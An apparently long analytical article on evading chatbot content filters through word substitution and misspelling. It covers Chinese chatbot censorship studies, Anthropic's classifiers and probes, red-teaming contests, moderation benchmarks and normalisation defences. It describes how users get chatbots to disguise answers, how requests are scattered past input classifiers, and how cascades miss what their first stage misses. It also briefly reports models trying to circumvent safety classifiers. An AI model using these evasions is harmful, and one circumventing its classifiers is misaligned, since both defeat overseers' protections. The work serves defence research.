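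In a further test, the researchers gave Kimi a scrambled phrase to hide the subject from its search stage. Kimi's model decoded the phrase and searched for it in its normal spelling, and the service then blocked the answer before any of it appeared. A filter can work again once another part of the system has restored the original words. This did not help the output filters, because they received the answer in its altered form.

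Ablove and colleagues report that all the queries eventually passed and produced relevant answers. They take this as evidence of a clear vulnerability in the filters. A relevant answer may still omit facts or repeat an official version, but they do not report how complete the answers were. They also did not test whether other readers could understand the altered text.

### How many would have passed unchanged?

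The study does not report the number of attempts for the modified queries, only that the method accounted for the models' "inherent stochasticity", meaning that the same question can produce different answers. It also had no control group of unmodified queries retried equally often, and it gives no separate results for substitution and misspelling. These omissions matter because the output filters were already inconsistent with unmodified queries.

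Let b be the probability that the service blocks an unmodified query on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − bⁿ.

With b = 0.6 and three attempts, this is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. So a query that the service blocks 60% of the time passes at least once with a probability of 78%, without any substitution. The effect of retries depends strongly on b:

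| Chance of a block on each attempt | At least one pass in 3 attempts | At least one pass in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 78% | 99% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is close to what happened on Kimi, whose filter blocked output 203 times out of a possible 410 (82 queries in five runs), or 49.5%. Retrying would help somewhat less than the table suggests, because this average combines queries that Kimi nearly always blocked with others that it blocked only once. Retries help much more with the second kind.

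The main measurements, which used unmodified queries, can serve as a rough control. They show that most of the output-blocked queries occasionally got past the output filter without substitution or misspelling. Of the 349 output-blocked cases, 320 (92%) avoided an output block in at least one of five runs, compared with the reported 100% after substitution or misspelling. Some of the 320 may have been refused or blocked in another way in the runs without an output block, so fewer than 92% may have produced a usable answer. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because the evasion test covered 197 distinct queries and not every combination of query and service.

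The 29 consistently blocked cases are therefore the most informative. They would be strong evidence that the changes worked if the changed versions passed on the first attempt, but much weaker evidence if each version needed 20 attempts. An unmodified query that was blocked five times in a row might still pass on a later attempt. If each attempt had a 60% chance of being blocked, five blocks in a row would happen about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so a few of the 29 may have been partly luck.

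The added instructions could also have helped by focusing the model on spelling, so that it wrote a shorter answer or skipped the search and left out the details that trigger the filter. A better test would compare three versions of each query, with the same number of attempts for each: the original, one with the substitution request, and one with a harmless style request, such as British spelling. The difference between the second and the third would show the effect of the changed words. To compare substitution with misspelling, the researchers would have to try both on the same queries.

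The study shows that each tested query had at least one version whose answer could pass the filter. This is already a problem for a company that must not generate any forbidden content. The published examples also show models applying the requested changes, which would defeat a filter that looks for exact matches. But the 100% success rate doesn't measure how much more often a changed answer passes than an unchanged one, so the published data don't establish that word substitution caused all these successes.

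A company can also limit the number of attempts. TC260's 2024 document requires companies to take measures, such as suspending service, when a user enters illegal information three times in a row or five times in one day. That would make it harder to keep repeating a question that the input filter recognises. It does less against a user whose question looks harmless, when only the chatbot's answer triggers a block.

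### Why the input blocks are stronger evidence

Retries can't easily explain the results for the input filters. An input filter receives the same text each time someone sends the same query, and four of the services blocked it each time. None of the 165 attempts passed Qwen's input filter. If each had even a 2% chance of passing, there would have been about a 96% chance of at least one getting through. So when a query passes after one word is changed, the change is the likely reason.

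Single words or short combinations triggered the filters without the rest of the question. Together with the effect of small spelling changes, this is what one would expect from a keyword filter, and it resembles WeChat's filtering of word combinations. Consistency alone is weaker evidence, because a trained classifier with a fixed threshold also returns the same result for the same text. A misspelling can mislead a classifier too.

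The differences between languages also suggest that the filters match words rather than meaning. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's input filter blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, although the service usually answered both in full in Chinese. A filter based on meaning should treat a question and its translation more alike. Separate word lists for Chinese and English would easily produce this pattern, though a classifier trained unevenly in the two languages might too.

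"The Song of Grass Mud Horse" was one of the phrases that triggered DeepSeek's input filter. The Grass Mud Horse is a Chinese internet joke whose name sounds like an obscenity, and users adopted it to mock censorship. Its inclusion suggests that the operator adds well-known disguises to the filter's list, as with "May 35th". Listing a disguise works once it is popular and everyone uses it in the same form, but it does not stop a substitute that one user has just agreed on with a chatbot.

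The evidence that the output filters match keywords is less direct. The researchers could send a single word to an input filter and see whether it was blocked, but text reaches the output filter only through the model, so they could not fully control what else it contained. They also had to guess which of several hundred words had caused a block. The partial overlap with the input lists and the success of simple changes make keyword matching plausible, but a classifier that fails on heavily misspelled text could have produced similar results.

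### What has changed since March 2025

Ablove and colleagues call their work a snapshot and say that all five services have changed since January 2025. In their conference slides, they add that Baidu-Chat began hosting DeepSeek's models and that Qwen, at first available only through Alibaba's business console, opened to the public. They also warn there that the services may stop sending blocked text to the browser. The exact rates may therefore no longer apply, and a company could have replaced a keyword filter without announcing it.

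The user's location seems to have mattered little at the time. The interim measures cover services for the public in mainland China, but the researchers accessed the chatbots from the United States and met the same kind of blocks. They had also tested the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, and DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked input consistently in all three places.

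Changing the spelling of an answer does not remove what a model learned in training. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, studied the effect of training on text that remains after state censorship. A model trained this way may be less likely to express views that censors routinely delete. The researchers built a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and found signs of this bias in every language model they evaluated.

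*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, found both complete refusals and evasive answers. It also cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, which found censorship-like behaviour in several languages, both in DeepSeek's R1 model and in smaller models trained on its output. A filter on DeepSeek's own service cannot be the only cause, because the smaller models do not run behind it. A disguised answer that gets past the output filter may therefore still give the official version of events.

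## Anthropic's classifiers and the move to reading the whole exchange

The filters on the Chinese chatbots probably match words, so changing a spelling is an obvious way to get past them. Anthropic's filters are trained classifiers that can recognise a subject in many wordings. They also cover a much narrower area, mainly information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Rewording still got past the first version. Anthropic's researchers traced part of the problem to how little of the conversation the output filter received, and in 2026 they described a replacement that reads each part of the answer together with the conversation. The new system did better in red-teaming, but so few attacks succeeded against any version that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

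### Two classifiers that read separately

Both 2025 classifiers are trained from what Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, a plain-language list of rules on what to allow and what to block. The rules allow high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers based on the rules. The researchers then vary these examples, for instance by rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and add harmless text to limit false positives. When a new kind of attack appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

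This system depends on the input classifier to detect any code that a user arranges with the model. If the input classifier misses the agreement, the output-only classifier cannot detect it.

To see how much each classifier contributed, the researchers ran a sample of their red-teaming prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. The 16% figure is so low probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so even an unguarded model often didn't answer the original question. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%. Adding the output-only classifier as well stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks, which brought the rate down to 0.5%.

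The red-teaming used a prototype. Sharma and colleagues were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. They offered up to $15,000 for one, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. No jailbreak they submitted got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, too many for a usable product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate and needed 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

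In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, and for five days nobody got it to answer all eight of the contest's questions. Four participants eventually did, one with a universal jailbreak. Replacing sensitive words with harmless ones was among the most successful methods, along with ciphers, role-play and hidden instructions. The contest was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and the researchers left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company could repair a weakness once it noticed the attack.

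### Reading the answer with the conversation

Cunningham and colleagues later attacked the two-classifier design more thoroughly. Red-teamers got past the output-only classifier by having the model reword its answers to look harmless, which made them somewhat less accurate. They got past the input classifier by scattering the parts of a request through a longer, harmless text. An attacker could combine the two methods so that neither classifier received anything plainly forbidden.

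To fix this, the researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the answer batch by batch in the context of the conversation. A customer who only wanted a fruit salad would have little reason to ask the recipe bot to write "PA" for the fruit's name. The new classifier can therefore treat the instruction that hid the fruit from the old filter as evidence of evasion. This evidence is far from conclusive, since people ask for abbreviations and invented names for many ordinary reasons, so the classifier still has to weigh it against the rest of the exchange.

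A scattered request also becomes easier to catch once the model starts to answer, because the model has to put the pieces together. Cunningham and colleagues found that the result often resembled the ciphers their input classifiers had learned to block.

The exchange classifier needed no separate training. The researchers took their input classifier, built from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3.5 model, and gave it the answer to read as well. Its training on coded communication may have helped it connect a request with a disguised answer. But the same training could have taught it to judge mainly by the prompt, a fault that Lenin and colleagues found in their guard. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a test for this. The fault may not matter much to a company that only wants to stop attacks, since blocking a suspicious prompt stops the answer too. It matters more to users whose suspicious-looking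 requests would have received harmless answers.

The system stores its work on the earlier text, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation with every batch. The exchange classifier still took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair, because a model the size of Haiku now read the answers instead of a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues note that one could keep an output-only classifier as an extra layer. Unlike the exchange classifier, it would never receive the prompt, so a user's cover story there could not influence it. The researchers chose the simpler system and tested the exchange classifier alone.

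### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can flag more exchanges without annoying users, because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is therefore

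1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. A factor of three came from building the second stage on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and from better engineering, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself.

The second stage receives only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can overrule a false alarm but cannot correct a miss. A disguised answer that the small classifier misses will get through, however good the large one is. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. This is sensible, but it protects better against disguises the company has already seen than against new ones.

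### A probe on the model's activations

The production system replaces the small classifier with something cheaper still. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. With ψₜ for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant, the probe's score is

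zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b.

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

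A probe might also be harder to fool with changed words. If the recipe bot writes "apple" for pineapple, it still has to give the right steps for a fruit with a tough skin and a core, so its activations may carry information about pineapples even though the word is missing from the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues generally that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible, but the published tests do not measure how well the probe recognises reworded answers.

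Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one spike could stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore train the probe on the average of the last M scores,

z̄ₜ = (1/M) × (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁),

where the m in the last subscript is the same number as M. They found that M = 16 worked best. Suppose that fifteen tokens score −2 and the sixteenth scores 8. Taken alone, the last token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is (8 − 30)/16 = −1.375, or about 20%. If all sixteen tokens score 2, the average is also 2 and the probability is 88%. The probe therefore reacts to a run of moderately suspicious tokens more strongly than to a single alarming one. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens. Anthropic had already tested moving averages in 2025,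 after finding that a probe that averaged over an entire long text could miss a short dangerous passage.

The training data create another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in the text a weight,

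wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over all positions s and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. They set τ to 1. With just two positions, one scoring −3 and the other 3, the second would receive 99.8% of the weight. The probe can thus rate the harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the harm begins. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange also receives a high weight, so the training punishes it severely. This suits a streaming filter, where one false alarm ends the answer.

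The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had not used to train the classifiers. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The red-teamers had also written these attacks for other systems and could not adapt them to the probe.

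The probe and the larger classifier also tended to disagree more than two separate classifiers did, so combining them caught attacks that either would have missed. In the production system, the probe reads all the traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

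If the classifier gave a disguised answer a score of −1 and the probe gave it 3, the final score would be 1.2, or a probability of 77%. An extreme enough score from either one can therefore override the other. But the probe still runs first, as in the cascade, so an exchange it does not escalate never reaches the classifier.

### How much better is the new system?

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying red-teamers to break them. For each system, participants had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

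| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output-only classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

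Red-teamers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at less than half the rate of the old system, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and the participants found two. Suppose that both systems were in fact equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the 921,000 queries in the comparison, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability of two or fewer is

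Σₖ₌₀² C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25.

Chance alone would therefore give the exchange classifier a result at least this good about 25% of the time. The same calculation gives 11% for the cascade and 15% for the production system, each compared with the old system. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a gap that large about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence that reading the exchange helps, but the calculation combines systems that differ in other ways and treats the vulnerabilities as independent. The evidence would be weaker if one participant found a weakness and submitted several variations of it.

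The exchange classifier used Haiku to read both the prompt and the answer, while the old system used a smaller model to read the answers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger model rather than the added context. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to test an output-only classifier of the same size as the exchange classifier.

The guarded models also differed, with the old classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protecting Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this should make little difference, because the 2025 work showed that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers. The earlier results support them, since safety training lowered the success rate only from 16% to 14%, while the classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. But those results come from a single model with and without safety training,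 so they don't show whether a more capable model can disguise its answers better. Team Hestia suspected a similar effect when it compared GPT-3.5 with Llama 2. If the same is true here, Opus 4 was harder to guard, and the comparison understates the benefit of the exchange classifier.

The conditions also changed between contests. For the cascade and the production system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers. But participants no longer had to spend credits on queries, which may have encouraged them to send more queries for each idea. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries even if the system were no harder to break.

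The time participants spent on successful attacks gives some support to the main result. Four methods got the old system to answer all eight questions with at least half the usual detail, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants found one vulnerability in the production system after 30 hours, but it did not produce answers to all eight questions. These times are self-reported, and two of the three figures each come from a single attack.

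The 13 vulnerabilities in the old system and the 8 in the newer ones include every kind of attack, and the researchers don't break out how many involved reworded answers. An exchange classifier should help most when an answer makes sense only to someone who has seen the request, but these results don't show how many such answers the old system let through or how many the newer ones stopped.

Paid contests can also miss weaknesses that other attackers find. No participant in the contest on the cascade got all eight answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In an earlier abstract, they had presented this cascade as the production-grade defence. The later production system has a cleaner record, but participants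 sent it only about a third as many queries as they had sent the cascade, and the researchers report no comparable result from experts.

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That compares it with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals measured in 2025, which amounted to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Compared with the table's 0.073% for the old design, the drop is about 32%. The production system also refuses more than the cascade, 500 exchanges in a million against 360, although it uses an eighth as much compute. Real traffic includes attacks, so some of these refusals may be correct, and the false positive rate could be lower than any of these figures.

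### Output classifiers in use in 2026

Anthropic's later models still run behind classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists safeguards against weapons-related misuse, including real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted, a bug bounty and ways to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, the model's cybersecurity safeguards have the same two stages as the January production system, in which a probe checks all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a classifier. If so, Anthropic has extended the design from weapons to a subject where harmless and harmful requests are much harder to tell apart.

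Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model has stronger cyber capabilities, and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. They block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the wider margin still disrupts customers' work when a filter stops legitimate security tasks.

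OpenAI has also used a two-stage filter. Cunningham and colleagues cite its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, in which a fast classifier checks whether the content concerns a sensitive subject such as biology. A second classifier, which needs more computation, checks only the content that the first one selects. Anthropic's first stage instead detects attempts to get past the safeguards. This difference could matter for reworded answers, because if OpenAI's first classifier labels a disguised biology answer as a recipe, the second will never check it, whereas a first stage trained on attacks might detect the disguise itself.

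A company can also look for disguised answers after the user has received them. A 2025 safeguards plan from Anthropic combines the real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that search past conversations for jailbreaks. Because these run after an answer is complete, they can examine all of it, and their results can help the company repair the live filter.

All of this depends on the filter running. During the paid red-teaming of Sharma and colleagues' prototype, before the public contest, a bug sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the cause. A much larger failure came to light in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the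 logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams.

Attempts to get past a classifier can also start with the model, without an attacker's help. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions. It found similar behaviour in Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. For both models, the incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic concluded that the models were trying to complete the user's task. Such workarounds need not involve changing words.

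## How well moderators read disguised text

Researchers have measured how well moderators read altered spellings by disguising existing texts and comparing a moderator's decisions on the original and disguised versions. This is a more direct test than red-teaming results such as Anthropic's, which combine many kinds of attack. Some large general models still recognise nearly everything, while others misjudge many texts they had judged correctly before, and smaller models improve considerably with training. However, a chatbot told to disguise its output writes the disguised text itself, for a user who already knows the code. The tests use disguises that a stranger could undo, so they leave more clues than a privately agreed code would.

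### Chinese characters taken apart

Many Chinese characters consist of simpler parts. The character 加 ("add"), for example, combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this structure to disguise Chinese texts, either by writing the parts side by side, as 力口, or by using similar-looking symbols from other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ. The disguised text looks nearly the same to a person, although a computer receives different characters.

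The 980 texts came from three existing collections of Chinese posts. The researchers labelled each text as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too unclear to decide. They also marked the words that decided the label, such as an insult. They made three altered versions of each text, changing only the decisive words, only the surrounding text, or both. Two annotators saw 572 altered characters out of context and named the original in 99% of their answers. Single characters therefore stayed legible, although a whole altered sentence may be harder to read.

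Twelve general models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, were instructed to moderate the texts. None was a purpose-built classifier, so the results do not directly measure the filters companies run behind their chatbots.

Over 176,916 comparisons, 24.3% of the decisions that the models made correctly on the original text became wrong when the text was disguised. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, from about 50% to 45%, because of every 100 decisions, about 12 changed from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. The starting accuracy was low partly because the labels were unclear, since human annotators also often disagreed. The share of correct decisions that became wrong is therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

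When the researchers disguised the full text, the models misjudged 31.7% of the texts they had originally judged correctly, and the share of harmful texts they missed rose by 12.5 percentage points. The models misjudged 22.7% when the researchers altered only the decisive words and 18.4% when they altered only the surrounding text. This difference in accuracy hardly changed after adjusting for the number of altered characters. The results suggest that a chatbot user may achieve much of the effect of changing everything by changing a few well-chosen words.

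The 18.4% is surprising because the insult itself was spelled normally in those versions. Strange characters nearby seem to make a model's decisions less reliable on both harmful and benign texts. On benign texts, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 78.3% across all versions. A filter that blocked anything oddly written would therefore produce many false positives. Wang and colleagues warn that mixed scripts, dialect and playful spelling are not harmful in themselves.

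The models also differed greatly. On a smaller set of 157 texts, with both the decisive words and their surroundings altered, five of the twelve kept the following shares of their correct decisions:

| Model | Characters split into parts | Symbols from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
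| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Google's Gemini performed almost as well on text with split characters as on undisguised text, so a model can learn to read this disguise. All five models did worse with symbols from other scripts than with split characters. When they were given the texts as images, the reverse was true on average, probably because カ looks like 力 in an image but has an unrelated code in a text file.

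Warning the models about disguised characters helped only a little. On average across the models and the three kinds of version, the share of correct decisions kept rose from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for foreign symbols. GPT-5.5 gained more than most. On texts fully disguised with foreign symbols, it kept 76.8% of its correct decisions with the warning, up from 66.7% without it.

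### Reading, recovering and judging

To find where moderators fail on disguised text, Wang and colleagues had each model copy the text as it appeared, write out the intended message, explain it briefly and choose a label. They then recorded the first step at which the output differed from the reference.

Suppose a recipe says 加糖 ("add sugar") and the disguised version splits the first character into 力口. A model fails to read the text if it copies the two parts incorrectly. It fails to recover the meaning if it copies them correctly but does not join them into 加. It fails to judge the text correctly if it recovers "add sugar" but labels the recipe abusive.

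In the disguised versions, the first error was in reading for 24.8% of the outputs, in recovery for 12.0% and in judgement for 32.8%. The remaining 30.4% were correct throughout. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary because the researchers had to decide how closely a copy must match the original. With looser or stricter limits, the share of reading failures ranged from 16.7% to 33.8%.

Some of the judgement failures were not caused by the disguise. The model had already labelled those texts wrongly in normal spelling, so restoring the characters would not correct the labels. A moderator can also sometimes judge a text correctly without restoring every word. About 45% of the labels were right, but only 30.4% of the outputs were right at every step, so roughly 15% of the outputs had the correct label despite a faulty copy or recovery.

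### The same requests in another language or encoding

A disguise can also change the whole text. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) translated 100 harmful requests into Chinese and put them into four other encodings, for example by replacing letters with similar-looking digits. These were existing user requests, so the test is closer to the work of an input filter than an output filter, which reads a chatbot's answers.

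The study compared eight systems. Five were general models instructed to act as judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the Chinese model GLM. The sixth was TypeSafe AI's Jev, which writes no text and only returns probabilities for questions a developer sets in advance. The other two were small safety classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The researchers gave each system the same content and applied the same rules to its answers wherever the format allowed. They measured the share of harmful texts that a system flagged in the original form but passed after the change.

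Jev and the five general judges each missed between 8% and 14% of the requests translated into Chinese. That is roughly 6 to 12 requests each, too few to rank the systems. Among the other disguises, Jev did worst on text in a standard computer encoding (10% missed) and text with digits in place of letters (9%). It missed nothing when the researchers replaced letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet.

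Some of these misses may have nothing to do with the disguise. When Li and colleagues sent unaltered requests again, the general judges changed their decision in 4.8% to 8.6% of cases, and Jev did so in 1%. A small effect on a general judge may therefore be ordinary variation, although these rates can't simply be subtracted from the 8% to 14% because they count changes in either direction, including on harmless requests. The same caution applies to the decisions lost in the test with Chinese characters.

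An earlier run also gave a misleading result. The model that produced the translations had silently refused 43% of the requests, and Jev appeared much more robust than the general judges, letting through 8% of requests compared with their 23% to 38%. The gap disappeared once the translations were complete. Presumably some judges had passed the refusals, which contained nothing harmful. A test on a chatbot could go wrong in the same way if it counted refusals that passed the filter as successful disguises.

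The study did not test the small classifiers on disguised requests, but it found a large gap between them and the general judges on undisguised text. The general judges detected 95% to 98% of the web pages and other tool results that contained hidden instructions, while Llama Guard 3 detected 30%. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 detected 64% after the researchers adjusted its threshold, because it would otherwise have flagged none. Llama Guard 3 detected 52% of fraudulent emails, the two GPT models 61% and 64%, and the GLM models 77% to 81%.

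These results partly reflect what the classifiers were designed to detect. Llama Guard's categories cover harmful content, and neither hidden instructions nor fraudulent emails fit them well. The comparison suggests that a specialised filter may not be better than a general model at every kind of moderation, but it doesn't show that small classifiers are worse at reading changed words.

Li and colleagues work at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, and none lists an affiliation with a company whose system they tested. Their paper has no statement on competing interests.

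### Restoring the spelling before judging

One way to repair a filter is normalisation, which restores standard spelling before the filter judges the text. The idea is older than today's chatbots. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a model that recognises misspelled words in front of a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. With W for the word recogniser and C for the classifier, the decision on a text x is

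C(W(x)).

The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. "Pinaepple" and "pineapple" share all three, so the recogniser represents them identically. An added or missing letter changes the representation, but usually leaves it close to that of the intended word. The recogniser also uses the neighbouring words.

To test the method, the researchers changed one letter per review, inside a word of at least four letters, and tried different changes until the classifier made a mistake. The accuracy of BERT, an earlier language model they had trained for the task, fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. Placing the best recogniser in front of it brought accuracy back up to 75.0%, and using an ordinary spell checker instead brought it to 67.0%. Training the classifier further on altered reviews, without a recogniser, raised accuracy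 only to 47.0%, because the classifier did not generalise to changes in new words.

The recogniser could leave a word outside its vocabulary unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary. Using the second recogniser restored the most words correctly, but neutral replacement protected BERT best. An attacker who tries many misspellings gains little if the classifier receives the same "a" for all of them. However, the recogniser sometimes changes correct words. In a second test, on whether two sentences mean the same thing, neutral replacement lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, partly because it replaced correctly spelled names.

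Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, worked on moderating disguised text messages at the telecoms company China Unicom, where senders of fraud, gambling and pornography alter words to get past the filters. They tested several versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 real messages.

| System | Accuracy | Average time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on messages and labels | 75.8% | 0.67 s |
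| The same, with 20,000 more disguised examples | 80.6% | 0.68 s |
| A separate model restores the text first | 83.4% | 1.42 s |
| Restoration learned during training | 86.6% | 0.71 s |

The separate restoration step helped but doubled the waiting time, which would be a serious drawback for a filter on streamed answers. The last system avoids this delay by giving the label at once. During training, it learned to mark the disguised words, name the type of disguise and write out the normal text before concentrating on the label. Huang and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless messages, no more than the version with a separate restoration step. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a far larger general model, reached 92.2% without special training, but it would be too slow and expensive to run on every message. These are a company's results on its own private data, and the company had not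 yet tried the system on live traffic.

Simple rules can also help a much smaller model. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters, developed at the company Billennium. Without further training of the classifier, using such rules to undo common disguises before classification raised its average F1 score on altered text by 6.9 percentage points and prevented about two thirds of the changes that disguises caused in its decisions.

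Normalising ordinary informal writing makes little difference to moderation. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) applied an OpenAI moderation model to 18,373 English, Korean and Vietnamese sentences, before and after normalisation. The model's decision changed for only 2.1% of them, and the share flagged rose from about 7.0% to 7.6%. The writers were generally not trying to get past a filter. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites research that found that large language models handle such text better than earlier systems without a separate normalisation step. Normalisation is therefore most useful for small filters and against deliberate misspelling.

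### Why "pinaepple" can be restored and "PA" cannot

Normalisation works only if the original word can still be worked out from the changed text. Suppose the supermarket from the earlier example puts a normaliser in front of its pineapple filter.

| Word in the recipe | Intended word | Likely result of normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| pinaepple | pineapple | pineapple |
| tbsp | tablespoon | tablespoon |
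| PA | pineapple | PA, or perhaps papaya |
| apple | pineapple | apple |

The misspelling keeps most of the information in the word. "Tbsp" keeps less, but cooks everywhere use it the same way, so a normaliser can learn it. "PA" has its meaning only because one user and the chatbot agreed on it. The letters fit "papaya" at least as well, and papaya also goes with mango and lime. If the normaliser guesses papaya, the filter receives a harmless recipe with no trace of the disguise. "Apple" is already a correct word, so the normaliser has nothing to restore.

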